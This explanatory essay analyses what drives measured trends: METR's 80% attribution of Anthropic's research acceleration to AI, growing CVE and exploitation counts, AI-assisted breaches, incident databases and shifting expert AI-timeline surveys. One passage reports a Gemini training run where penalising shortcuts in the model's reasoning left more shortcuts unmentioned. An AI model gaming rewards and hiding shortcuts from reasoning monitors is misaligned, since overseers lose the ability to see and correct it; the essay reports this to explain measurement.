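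The interviews support the same conclusion. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they had found very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Staff also described early signs of Claude doing research on its own in several parts of the training process, though METR heard that most of the speed-up still came from AI assisting people.

The process of elimination can credit AI with the effects of causes it leaves out. For example, if METR gave too little credit to Anthropic's researchers, it would mistake a run of good ideas they had without AI for an effect of AI. METR acknowledges that its estimate might be too high because of non-AI causes of research progress.

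Rodriguez also cites the timing as evidence. The pace picked up around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic was fairly confident in its August 2026 risk report that factors other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up. If they are right, the October timing is only weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

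In METR's account, therefore, other causes started the acceleration and AI sustained it. Suppose that in late 2025 other causes added 0.6 to a pace of 1 and AI added 0.3, and that a year later other causes add 0.18 and AI adds 0.72. The pace is 1.9 at both dates, so the AECI would show a steady slope. This requires AI's contribution to grow about as fast as the others faded. The increase from 1% to 26% makes that believable, but the index alone can't confirm it.

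In this example, AI's share averages 57% over the year but reaches 80% by the end. METR's 80% likewise describes the acceleration as of October 2026, whereas the 1.9 is an average since October 2025. Multiplying the two figures assumes that the current pace is close to the average. METR has seen signs that some growth rates rose further in recent months, so the current pace may be higher than the average.

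### What does an 80% share mean?

If the current pace is 1.9 times the old one, the acceleration is 0.9. An additive split gives AI 80% of that:

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The old pace plus AI's part is then 1.72, and the pace without AI is 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18. A logarithmic split gives AI 80% of the logarithm:

1.9<sup>0.8</sup> = 1.67

The other causes supply the remaining factor of 1.9<sup>0.2</sup> = 1.14, which is also the pace without AI.

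Each split implies a different counterfactual. Under the additive split, AI adds 0.72 of a year's progress at the old pace to every year, whatever else the company does. This would be right if AI and the other causes improved separate parts of the work. Under the logarithmic split, AI multiplies whatever pace Anthropic would otherwise have had by 1.67, which would be right if AI sped up every researcher by the same factor, including the new ones.

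| Current pace | Old pace with AI's part only (additive) | Old pace with AI's part only (logarithmic) | Pace without AI (additive) | Pace without AI (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.41 | 1.40 | 1.25 |

The choice of split hardly matters at 1.9 and matters somewhat more at 3. Uncertainty about the pace matters much more than either.

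The table also holds AI's share at 80% in every row, which an argument by elimination doesn't justify. METR's central figures imply that other causes raised the pace by 0.18. If other causes did add 0.18 but Ord is right that the pace is only 1.4, AI supplied 0.22 of an acceleration of 0.4, or 55%. If the pace is 3, AI supplied 1.82 of an acceleration of 2, or 91%. A different estimate of the acceleration therefore implies a different share for AI.

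### Are the researchers twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's staff report gains much larger than a factor of 1.7. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. The respondents put little effort into their answers, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

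The two numbers could still both be right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

AI research improves algorithms, while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If they supply two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

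Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so doubling the rate requires four times the labor and tripling it requires nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labor speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the required speed-up may be around 10x after several months.

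The agreement with the staff's 12 is weaker support than it looks. Running the simplest version backward, with half of progress from algorithms and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, a labor speed-up of *u* gives an overall pace of:

0.5 + 0.5 × √*u*

A speed-up of 12 gives a pace of 2.2. If staff overestimate their speed-up by a factor of 1.5, as participants in METR's first developer trial did, the true speed-up is 8 and the pace is 1.9. If they overestimate it threefold, the true speed-up is 4 and the pace is 1.5. Because of the square root, even a threefold difference in speed-up leaves the pace within METR's range, so the polls do little to narrow that range. Kwa's estimate from merged code, which puts the speed-up from coding agents above 2, doesn't narrow it much either.

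How much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress is disputed. In the spring, when staff were reporting a speed-up of about 4 from Mythos, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a speed-up roughly ten times as large. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, was very skeptical and thought that a 40-fold acceleration of labor would far more than double progress. The formula above gives 3.7 times for a speed-up of 40, which is consistent with Greenblatt's view. But if Anthropic's spring estimate was right, even a true 12-fold productivity gain would fall well short of doubling progress, and AI could not have caused most of METR's acceleration.

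### AI use that needs more compute

METR's exclusion of training compute does not address the compute that Anthropic uses for research. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that counting this compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. Tadepalli had previously defended METR's finding that the pace had doubled.

The argument uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to:

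labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Labor includes work by people and AI. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Suppose AI raises labor fourfold and Anthropic raises research compute fourfold to match. Progress then becomes four times as fast, with labor contributing a factor of 4<sup>0.55</sup> = 2.1 and compute a factor of 4<sup>0.45</sup> = 1.9. On a logarithmic scale, labor supplies 55% of the gain. Applying this split to METR's 80% would leave 44% for AI's labor and move 36% to research compute. Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on this particular equation.

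Whether this corrects METR's estimate depends on the question. If AI had never sped up the researchers, Anthropic would have had no reason to add the matching compute, and neither part of the gain would have occurred. So 80% can still be right as an estimate of how much of the gain would not have happened without AI. If a government had instead capped research compute while AI stayed as useful as it is, only labor's part of the gain would remain. Tadepalli concludes that the split supports rules restricting research compute, and the lower share is the right one for evaluating such rules.

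A cap on Anthropic's research compute might have a larger effect than the model predicts, because it would reduce the number of AI agents as well as the number of experiments. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time.

However, Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than its records. If a chip shortage kept the company from giving its researchers as much compute as they wanted, compute contributed less to the acceleration and AI labor contributed more.

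### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings relied on the redacted evidence, and they did. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

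Because of redactions, there is much less published support for the 80% attribution than for the 1.9 measurement. Test scores can show that a company has sped up without revealing how. To explain the speed-up, METR would have to describe which parts of the research got faster and by how much, which Anthropic wants to keep from its competitors.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the danger. Many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he was more reserved about its central number, writing that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

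Mother Jones quotes one skeptic of runaway AI progress who thought the report was "missing too much", and describes others who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR disclosed that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and says that its updated rules would require anyone in that position to step aside. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access and free use of their models.

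METR's record suggests that it is willing to contradict Anthropic. When METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR especially criticized the staff survey, citing the small sample, the wording of the questions and METR's own earlier evidence that people answer such questions badly. This independence makes deliberate distortion less likely, but honest mistakes in interpreting ambiguous evidence are still possible, and other researchers could catch them only if they could see the evidence.

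### Why the attribution matters for Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's precautions to what its AI can do, contains a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways of reaching it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, under these conditions:

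- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline pace.
- The comparison uses both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest extended progress it has observed without them.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or compute.
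- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The causal condition is fairly easy to meet because it requires a plausible and substantial contribution. METR's 80% is more than enough, and even Tadepalli's share of under 50% might be. The condition on pace is harder to meet, since METR's estimate of 1.9 is just short of 2, though its interval includes 2. Doubling the pace Anthropic would have had without AI is harder still. If that pace would have been 1.18, as in the additive split, 1.9 is only 1.6 times as fast, and Anthropic would have to reach 2.36 to double it. Under the logarithmic split, it would have to reach 2.27. A low historical baseline also matters, because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period, not the average one.

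Anthropic's public position changed several times during 2026. In its August risk report, the company said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2." It thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends, but not in starting them. METR reviewed this section of the report with access to the private version and judged that the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, which is consistent with the public statement but closer to 2 than a reader would likely have guessed.

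METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. Informed people could reasonably disagree because the estimate was so close to 2 and the other conditions were open to judgment.

Over the following weeks the published estimates rose. Anthropic gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the documentation for its Claude Opus 5.5 model and about 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5, before METR arrived at 1.9. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings show how its account developed:

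| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. |
| November 2 | It had already failed to identify one in time, and might "imminently meet" the threshold. |
| November 9 | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. |

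The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress. The policy also allows Anthropic to act on what it expects, which is sensible because test scores lag behind the research that produced them. If the company waited for a clear break in the AECI, the faster research would have been under way for months by then.

But a determination that relies on forecasts is harder to check than one that relies on scores. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it redacted its forecasts for those models from METR's report. Cotra had concluded four days earlier, based on past progress, that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic reached the same result in its filing by relying on forecasts, so the filing does not confirm METR's figures for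 the past year.

The determination triggers the company's planned precautions. Anthropic intends to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for threats from insiders, including its own AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and says it will report on its progress, subject to outside review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole AI industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. In the November 10 filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

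## What lies behind rising counts of incidents, attacks and flaws?

METR studied Anthropic's acceleration from inside the company, with its records to hand. People who count AI-related harm usually have only what victims, researchers and journalists notice and decide to report. A published count is therefore the product of four factors:

recorded count = uses of AI × harmful events per use × share detected × share of detected events reported

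The invented figures below show how a count can triple while AI gets safer to use.

| Factor | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Harmful events per million uses | 100 | 50 | × 0.5 |
| Share detected | 20% | 25% | × 1.25 |
| Share of detected events reported | 50% | 60% | × 1.2 |
| Recorded count | 100 | 300 | × 3 |

Each use is half as likely to cause harm, but the true number of harmful events has doubled, from 1,000 to 2,000. The first fact matters more to someone deciding whether to use the system, and the second to a hospital or police force that deals with the results. In a logarithmic split, greater use accounts for 126% of the rise in recorded events, detection for 20%, reporting for 17% and the lower rate of harm for −63%. These shares are only an accounting split, because the factors can affect one another. For example,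 a safer product can attract more users, and a frightening incident can make people more watchful.

### A hundred thousand software flaws

Security researchers give each publicly known software flaw a number in a shared catalog called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

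The count of these flaws rises when somebody finds one and gets it a number in the catalog. It therefore depends on how many flaws existing software contains, what share of them people or AI systems find, and what share of those enter the catalog. Many of the flaws are years old, and a flaw is not itself a harmful event.

Early in the year, most of the growth came from the last factor. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found 20,293 entries for January to April, 46% above a forecast of 13,873. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, went from 785 entries in the same months of 2025 to 4,313, largely by numbering old flaws that it had previously listed only under its own scheme. VulnCheck, which also assigns numbers, went from 26 to 837. Gamblin says these two organizations explain almost all of the overshoot, but their 4,339 extra entries are only about two thirds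 of it. The other third arose because the forecast was about 2,070 below the count for the same months of 2025 in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

That explanation soon stopped being enough. Gamblin's revised forecast for November was 5,593 entries, but Epoch AI's data show 17,223. To keep changes in who reports from distorting the trend, Epoch AI (2026) also tracks a fixed panel of 21 well-known organizations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Linux. The panel excludes VulnCheck and includes GitHub only for flaws in its own products. Organizations on the panel published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in July, five times their monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its ability to find flaws on its own. The monthly total from all organizations rose by about 3,400 between January and July, and the panel accounted for at least 2,000 of that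 increase. So most of the increase in serious flaws came from established organizations, not from GitHub's old entries.

Tracking a fixed panel doesn't hold constant how hard people look for flaws. Epoch AI says that part of the spike may come from greater interest in finding them. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google itself found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one July update to Chrome. A panel member can also change its reporting rules. After Linux gained the right to assign its own flaw numbers in February 2024, it began numbering thousands of routine bug fixes, and its count rose sharply.

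### How many of the flaws are due to AI?

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing", but the directly documented share is far smaller. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery in two datasets, equal to 3% of the entries published in the first half of the year. This is a minimum, because CVE entries have no standard tag for AI and cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws without requesting a CVE number, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

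The case that AI is responsible for a majority of entries therefore relies on timing. VulnCheck compared software suppliers' counts across years and inferred AI's influence from the jumps after April. If the 2025 pace had continued, the catalog would have gained roughly 43,800 entries from January to November instead of 106,000, so the excess is 59% of the total. If AI had only added to what people would have found anyway, it would need to account for about 85% of that excess to be responsible for a majority of all entries, and GitHub's old flaws already account for some of it.

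But AI can find a flaw that a person would have found a month later, so "Most flaws were found with AI" could be true even if AI caused less than half of the entries. Duplicate findings are evidence of this overlap. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that about 1,650 of the project's findings turned out to be duplicates, and argues that the longer a finding waits, the likelier it is that somebody else gets there first. Given the size and timing of the jumps at large suppliers, Bressers is probably right about how the flaws were found, but it is much less certain what share of the entries AI caused.

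Human reviewers also limit how fast AI findings reach the catalog. Glasswing had 37,966 findings by November 2, but VulnCheck could trace only 442 catalog entries to Anthropic. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If Anthropic doubled its reviewers, the number of catalog entries could rise with no change in its models. The review is necessary, though. The maintainer of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

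### What a steady 1.4% shows

Attackers use only a small share of recorded flaws. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) cites VulnCheck's figure of about 1.4% and its description of that share as stable. The share has been fairly stable within 2026 but has fallen over a longer period. Garrity gives 2.7% for late 2023, and VulnCheck (2026) reports adding 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, about 1.8% of the flaws recorded that year.

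Even a constant share of a growing total means more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, 48,000 entries would bring 670 exploited flaws and 100,000 would bring 1,400. Three lists of exploited flaws, including one from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, all show a rise:

| List | 2025 | 2026 | Change in monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November | +77% |
| Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August | +67% |
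| CISA | 245 | 283 by about the end of October | +39% |

The CISA figures come from NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). In July, Business Standard reported no rise on the same list, so the increase either happened later or took time to appear there.

The lists differ in size because their compilers accept different evidence. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 newly listed flaws on its decoy machines, and only 12 were on CISA's list. The percentages differ partly because VulnCheck's 1.4% divides all flaws newly known to be exploited, however old, by the number of new entries, while Google's 0.23% counts only flaws disclosed this year. Neither percentage measures the chance that attackers will eventually use a given flaw, because they have had little time to exploit this year's flaws.

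A fairer comparison counts exploitation within the same length of time after each flaw's publication. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in the comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. The number of new entries had risen sharply, so each flaw's chance of early exploitation had fallen. This fits Gamblin's view that the extra entries from GitHub and VulnCheck mattered little to attackers.

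Exploitation appears to have sped up in the second half of the year. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws by the end of June, or 83 a month. If that figure is comparable with VulnCheck's later total of 1,363, the pace since then has been almost 200 a month, and exploitation has grown about as fast as the catalog. Garrity's July conclusion that the impact had been "real but modest" may already be out of date.

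More disclosure may itself have caused some of this exploitation. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) attributes most of the growth to flaws that were already public. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into working attacks. Better detection could also explain part of the rise, since VulnCheck's list depends on how many organizations look for attacks and publish what they see.

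Garrity reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Attackers appear to be moving faster, but some of that fall would happen even if their behavior hadn't changed. When the number of new flaws grows quickly, recent ones make up more of the flaws attackers can choose from, so the typical exploited flaw is younger.

### When is a breach an AI attack?

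Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, after fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day, at least eight times the earlier rate. An increase of that size is unlikely to be chance, but the count covers all unauthorized access, with or without AI. The claim that many of the breaches involved AI is therefore a judgment about the cause, which the count can't confirm. There may also have been fewer attacks than reports. If intruders break into one supplier that stores data for 300 companies, that attack could produce 300 reports.

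Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had more direct grounds for mentioning AI because it described the attackers' tools. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the agency saw "a marked rise" since September in attacks that paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. This supports the claim that more attackers are using AI, but "a marked rise" is too vague to divide among causes. The agency also said that the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Some of the attackers might have succeeded without AI, only more slowly.

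Investigators can sometimes find traces of AI in the attack itself. In May, Google reported that criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool. The signs in the code included an invented severity score and textbook formatting (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Google can also draw on its incident-response business, Mandiant, and its AI model, Gemini (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026).

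Each kind of evidence misses different attacks. A company can see misuse of its own model, but nobody has central records when attackers run an open model on their own computers, one of the methods the British agency described. Attackers can remove an invented severity score from their code once they know that investigators look for it. If attackers switch to open models and remove such clues, the number of confirmed AI attacks could fall while the true number rises.

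### What incident databases count

Public databases of AI incidents mostly depend on the news. The OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches news articles for AI incidents, but acknowledges that the monitor probably finds only some of them. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, the monitor's count can rise even if AI causes no more harm than before.

Incident counts also depend on how a database handles duplicates. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-edited collection that began publicly in 2020, groups several news reports under one incident, so a count of reports measures publicity as well as harm. Its editors changed their scheme after two years. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a separate category for risks that had not yet caused harm, and a "variant" category for repeated failures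 of the same system. The change makes sense for people who want to learn from past failures, but it makes the count less useful as a measure of total harm. A chatbot may add one incident whether it gives the same dangerous advice to ten people or ten thousand. A graph that added risks to incidents only after the change would also show a jump that had nothing to do with AI.

The Loss of Control Observatory's count nearly doubled between June and July, but it relies on users' posts, so one widely shared post could encourage hundreds of people to describe similar experiences.

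### Behavior that becomes harder to see

Changes in AI systems can also affect how often people detect bad behavior. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

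Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Whether the model improved, and by how much, depends on what the two percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all shortcuts taken, then for every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, 89 were open and 11 silent. Afterwards there were about 35 open and 20 silent, so total shortcuts fell by 45%, while open ones fell by 61%. If they are shares of all attempts at a task, silent shortcuts rose by 25 per 100 attempts, and the total fell only if the model had originally taken open shortcuts in more than 41 of every 100 attempts.

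In either case, the penalty lowered the share of shortcuts that a reader of the reasoning could detect. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The result also shows why a falling incident count is not necessarily good news, especially when developers have trained a model against the same signal used to count incidents.

### Data that would separate the factors

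Usage figures would help most, because dividing a count by usage gives a rate. AI companies know how many conversations and agent tasks they handle each month. If they published these totals, the Observatory could at least check whether use had also doubled between June and July. For software flaws, the equivalent figure is the amount of searching done, such as how much code people scanned and how much computing power they used. Usage figures for open models would still be missing, since no single company has data on all their use.

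Audits with a fixed amount of effort would measure the rate of harm without relying on anyone to report it. An auditor could examine a random sample of conversations every month, using the same criteria each time. The sample would have to be large, because at the rates in the opening example, 10,000 conversations would contain about one harmful event last year and half an event this year, too few to compare. A million would contain about 100 and 50, enough to detect the fall. Only an AI grader could read that many, and the auditor would have to keep using the same version, because a grader that caught more of the harm would make the rate appear to rise.

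For flaws, the auditor could run the same AI model with the same budget on new code every quarter. If it found more flaws over time, that would suggest the code had got worse. Running newer models on the same old code would show how much the search for flaws had improved.

Duplicates can also help estimate how many flaws a program has. Suppose two teams search the same program independently, and one finds 60 flaws and the other 50, with 20 in common. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so its 50 are probably about a third of the total, which suggests around 150. If both teams use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low.

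Finally, the reporting rules have to stay the same, or whoever keeps the count has to apply the old and new rules side by side for a while. The European Union changed its rules in the middle of the 2026 surge. Since September, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) notes that companies still have to work out when they count as "aware" of one. A list of exploited flaws that starts to include these reports could grow suddenly in the autumn even if attackers did nothing new. Marking the entries that exist only because of the new duty would let analysts remove them and continue the old series.

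## Why do the forecasts of expert surveys and panels move?

A survey average, like an incident count, depends on who supplies the data and what they are asked for. It can move because respondents change their minds, different people respond, the organizers reword the question, or time has passed since the last survey. Readers who hear that experts now expect AI sooner usually assume that the experts changed their minds.

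### Changed minds and different people

Suppose academics give an average chance of 20% that AI will reach some milestone by 2035, and staff at AI laboratories give 50%. If academics make up 80% of the respondents, the overall average is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26%. A year later, academics give 25% and laboratory staff 55%, but academics are now only 60% of the respondents. The new average is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 55 = 37%. The overall average has risen by 11 points, although each group's average has risen by only 5.

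In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published what became the standard way to divide such a change:

change in average = Σ (mean share × change in forecast) + Σ (mean forecast × change in share)

Each sum runs over the groups, and "mean" is the average of the old and new values. The mean shares here are 70% and 30%, and the mean forecasts are 22.5% and 52.5%.

- Changed minds: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5 points
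- Composition: 22.5 × (−0.2) + 52.5 × 0.2 = 6 points

More than half of the rise comes from the change in who answered.

Using the halfway values averages the results of the two possible orders, as the Shapley average did for compute and algorithms. If the laboratory staff's figure had risen to 65% instead of 55%, changed minds would account for 7 points at the old shares and 9 at the new ones, and Kitagawa's formula would give 8. In the original example, the old and new shares give the same result because both groups rose by the same amount.

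The formula corrects only for changes in the mix of groups the analyst defined. If the second survey happened to reach younger academics, who expected AI sooner, the formula would count the resulting difference in forecasts as changed minds. It also fails when people switch groups. Suppose a panel has ten researchers, eight of them academics averaging 20% and two of them laboratory staff averaging 50%. One academic, whose forecast is 34%, takes a job at a laboratory. Nobody has changed their mind and the overall average is still 26%, but the group averages have fallen to 18% and 45%. Kitagawa's formula would attribute a 2.8-point fall in the overall average to changed minds and a 2.8-point rise to composition.

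### The 13-year fall in 2023

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when every occupation will be fully automatable. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds of the survey so far.

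| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The most discussed change is in the every-task date, which moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes this change in detail. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average curve reached 50%.

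Kitagawa's formula can be applied directly to the probability for a fixed year, but not to a date produced in this way, because the date is not an average of respondents' dates. Dates also exaggerate small changes of opinion wherever the curve is flat. The 2022 curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, so if it rose in a straight line between those points, it gave 2047 a 33% chance. The 2023 curve gave 2047 a 50% chance. The 13-year fall in the date is therefore the same revision as a rise of about 17 percentage points in the probability for 2047, or less if the 2022 curve was steeper early on.

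The sample changed substantially between the two rounds. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to half of the researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it wrote to researchers who had published at six venues and offered each respondent $50. But where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample, so adding the other venues could not have moved those averages much. The largest demographic gap they mention is that respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Even if the sample had gone from having no such respondents to having only them, the expected date would have moved by only about 11 years.

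Nonresponse is harder to dismiss as a cause of the shift. Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part, and after a year of headlines about ChatGPT, the people most impressed may have been more likely to answer. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague to discourage this, and they found no sign of a large bias. Most of the 13-year shift seems likely to reflect people changing their minds.

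It is unclear what changed the forecasts, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicized open letters about AI risk all appeared between the surveys, so researchers saw better systems and heard more alarm in the same months. Their forecasts for particular tasks hardly moved. For 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both years, the expected date came forward by 1.0 year on average, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. Respondents apparently became much more confident that AI would eventually do everything without expecting it to do most of the listed tasks much sooner. These answers can be consistent, since the date when AI can do every task depends on the last and hardest one, but they are a reason to doubt that respondents based their long-range forecasts on their short-range ones.

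### What wording can do

The two questions in the table are close to equivalent, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the dates differ by 56 to 104 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the gap in the first round. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. They assigned most questions at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain it. Only the every-task question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the every-occupation question comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs.

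The format of the answer also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asks half of the respondents for the year in which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, respondents given the first format put machine intelligence 17 years away, and those given the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight and arrive at 24. If they had dropped the second format that year, the published date would have been 2040 instead of 2047, even if everyone's opinions were the same. However, wording cannot explain why the combined date was earlier in 2023 than in 2022, because the questions were nearly identical and even the later of the two 2023 results, 2057, comes before the combined 2022 date.

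Surveys that define their terms differently can produce forecasts that are hard to compare. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is easier to achieve than outperforming people at every task, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable with its own.

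Analysts' choices can also move the date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgment. AI Impacts first published the date from the 2022 survey as 2059, and it became 2060 after small changes to the code and the data cleaning.

### The passage of time

A forecast can be given as a date or as a number of years from now, and if the date stays the same, the number of years falls as time passes. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts described its timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years were the time that had passed since 2016. Over the whole series, the wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 at the end of 2024, and the passage of time accounts for 8 of those 27 years.

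Forecasters can also change their views without changing their dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks that machine intelligence, if it hasn't yet arrived, has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. The date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving is then always 13.5 years away, so that date should move a year later with each year that passes without machine intelligence. If the date stays the same, the forecaster has come to expect faster progress. A forecaster who ties the arrival to a specific event, such as the completion of a particular computer, has no such reason to move the date. The published averages include both kinds of forecaster.

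### Newer surveys

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026, and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate. The every-task date moved another five years earlier, to 2042.

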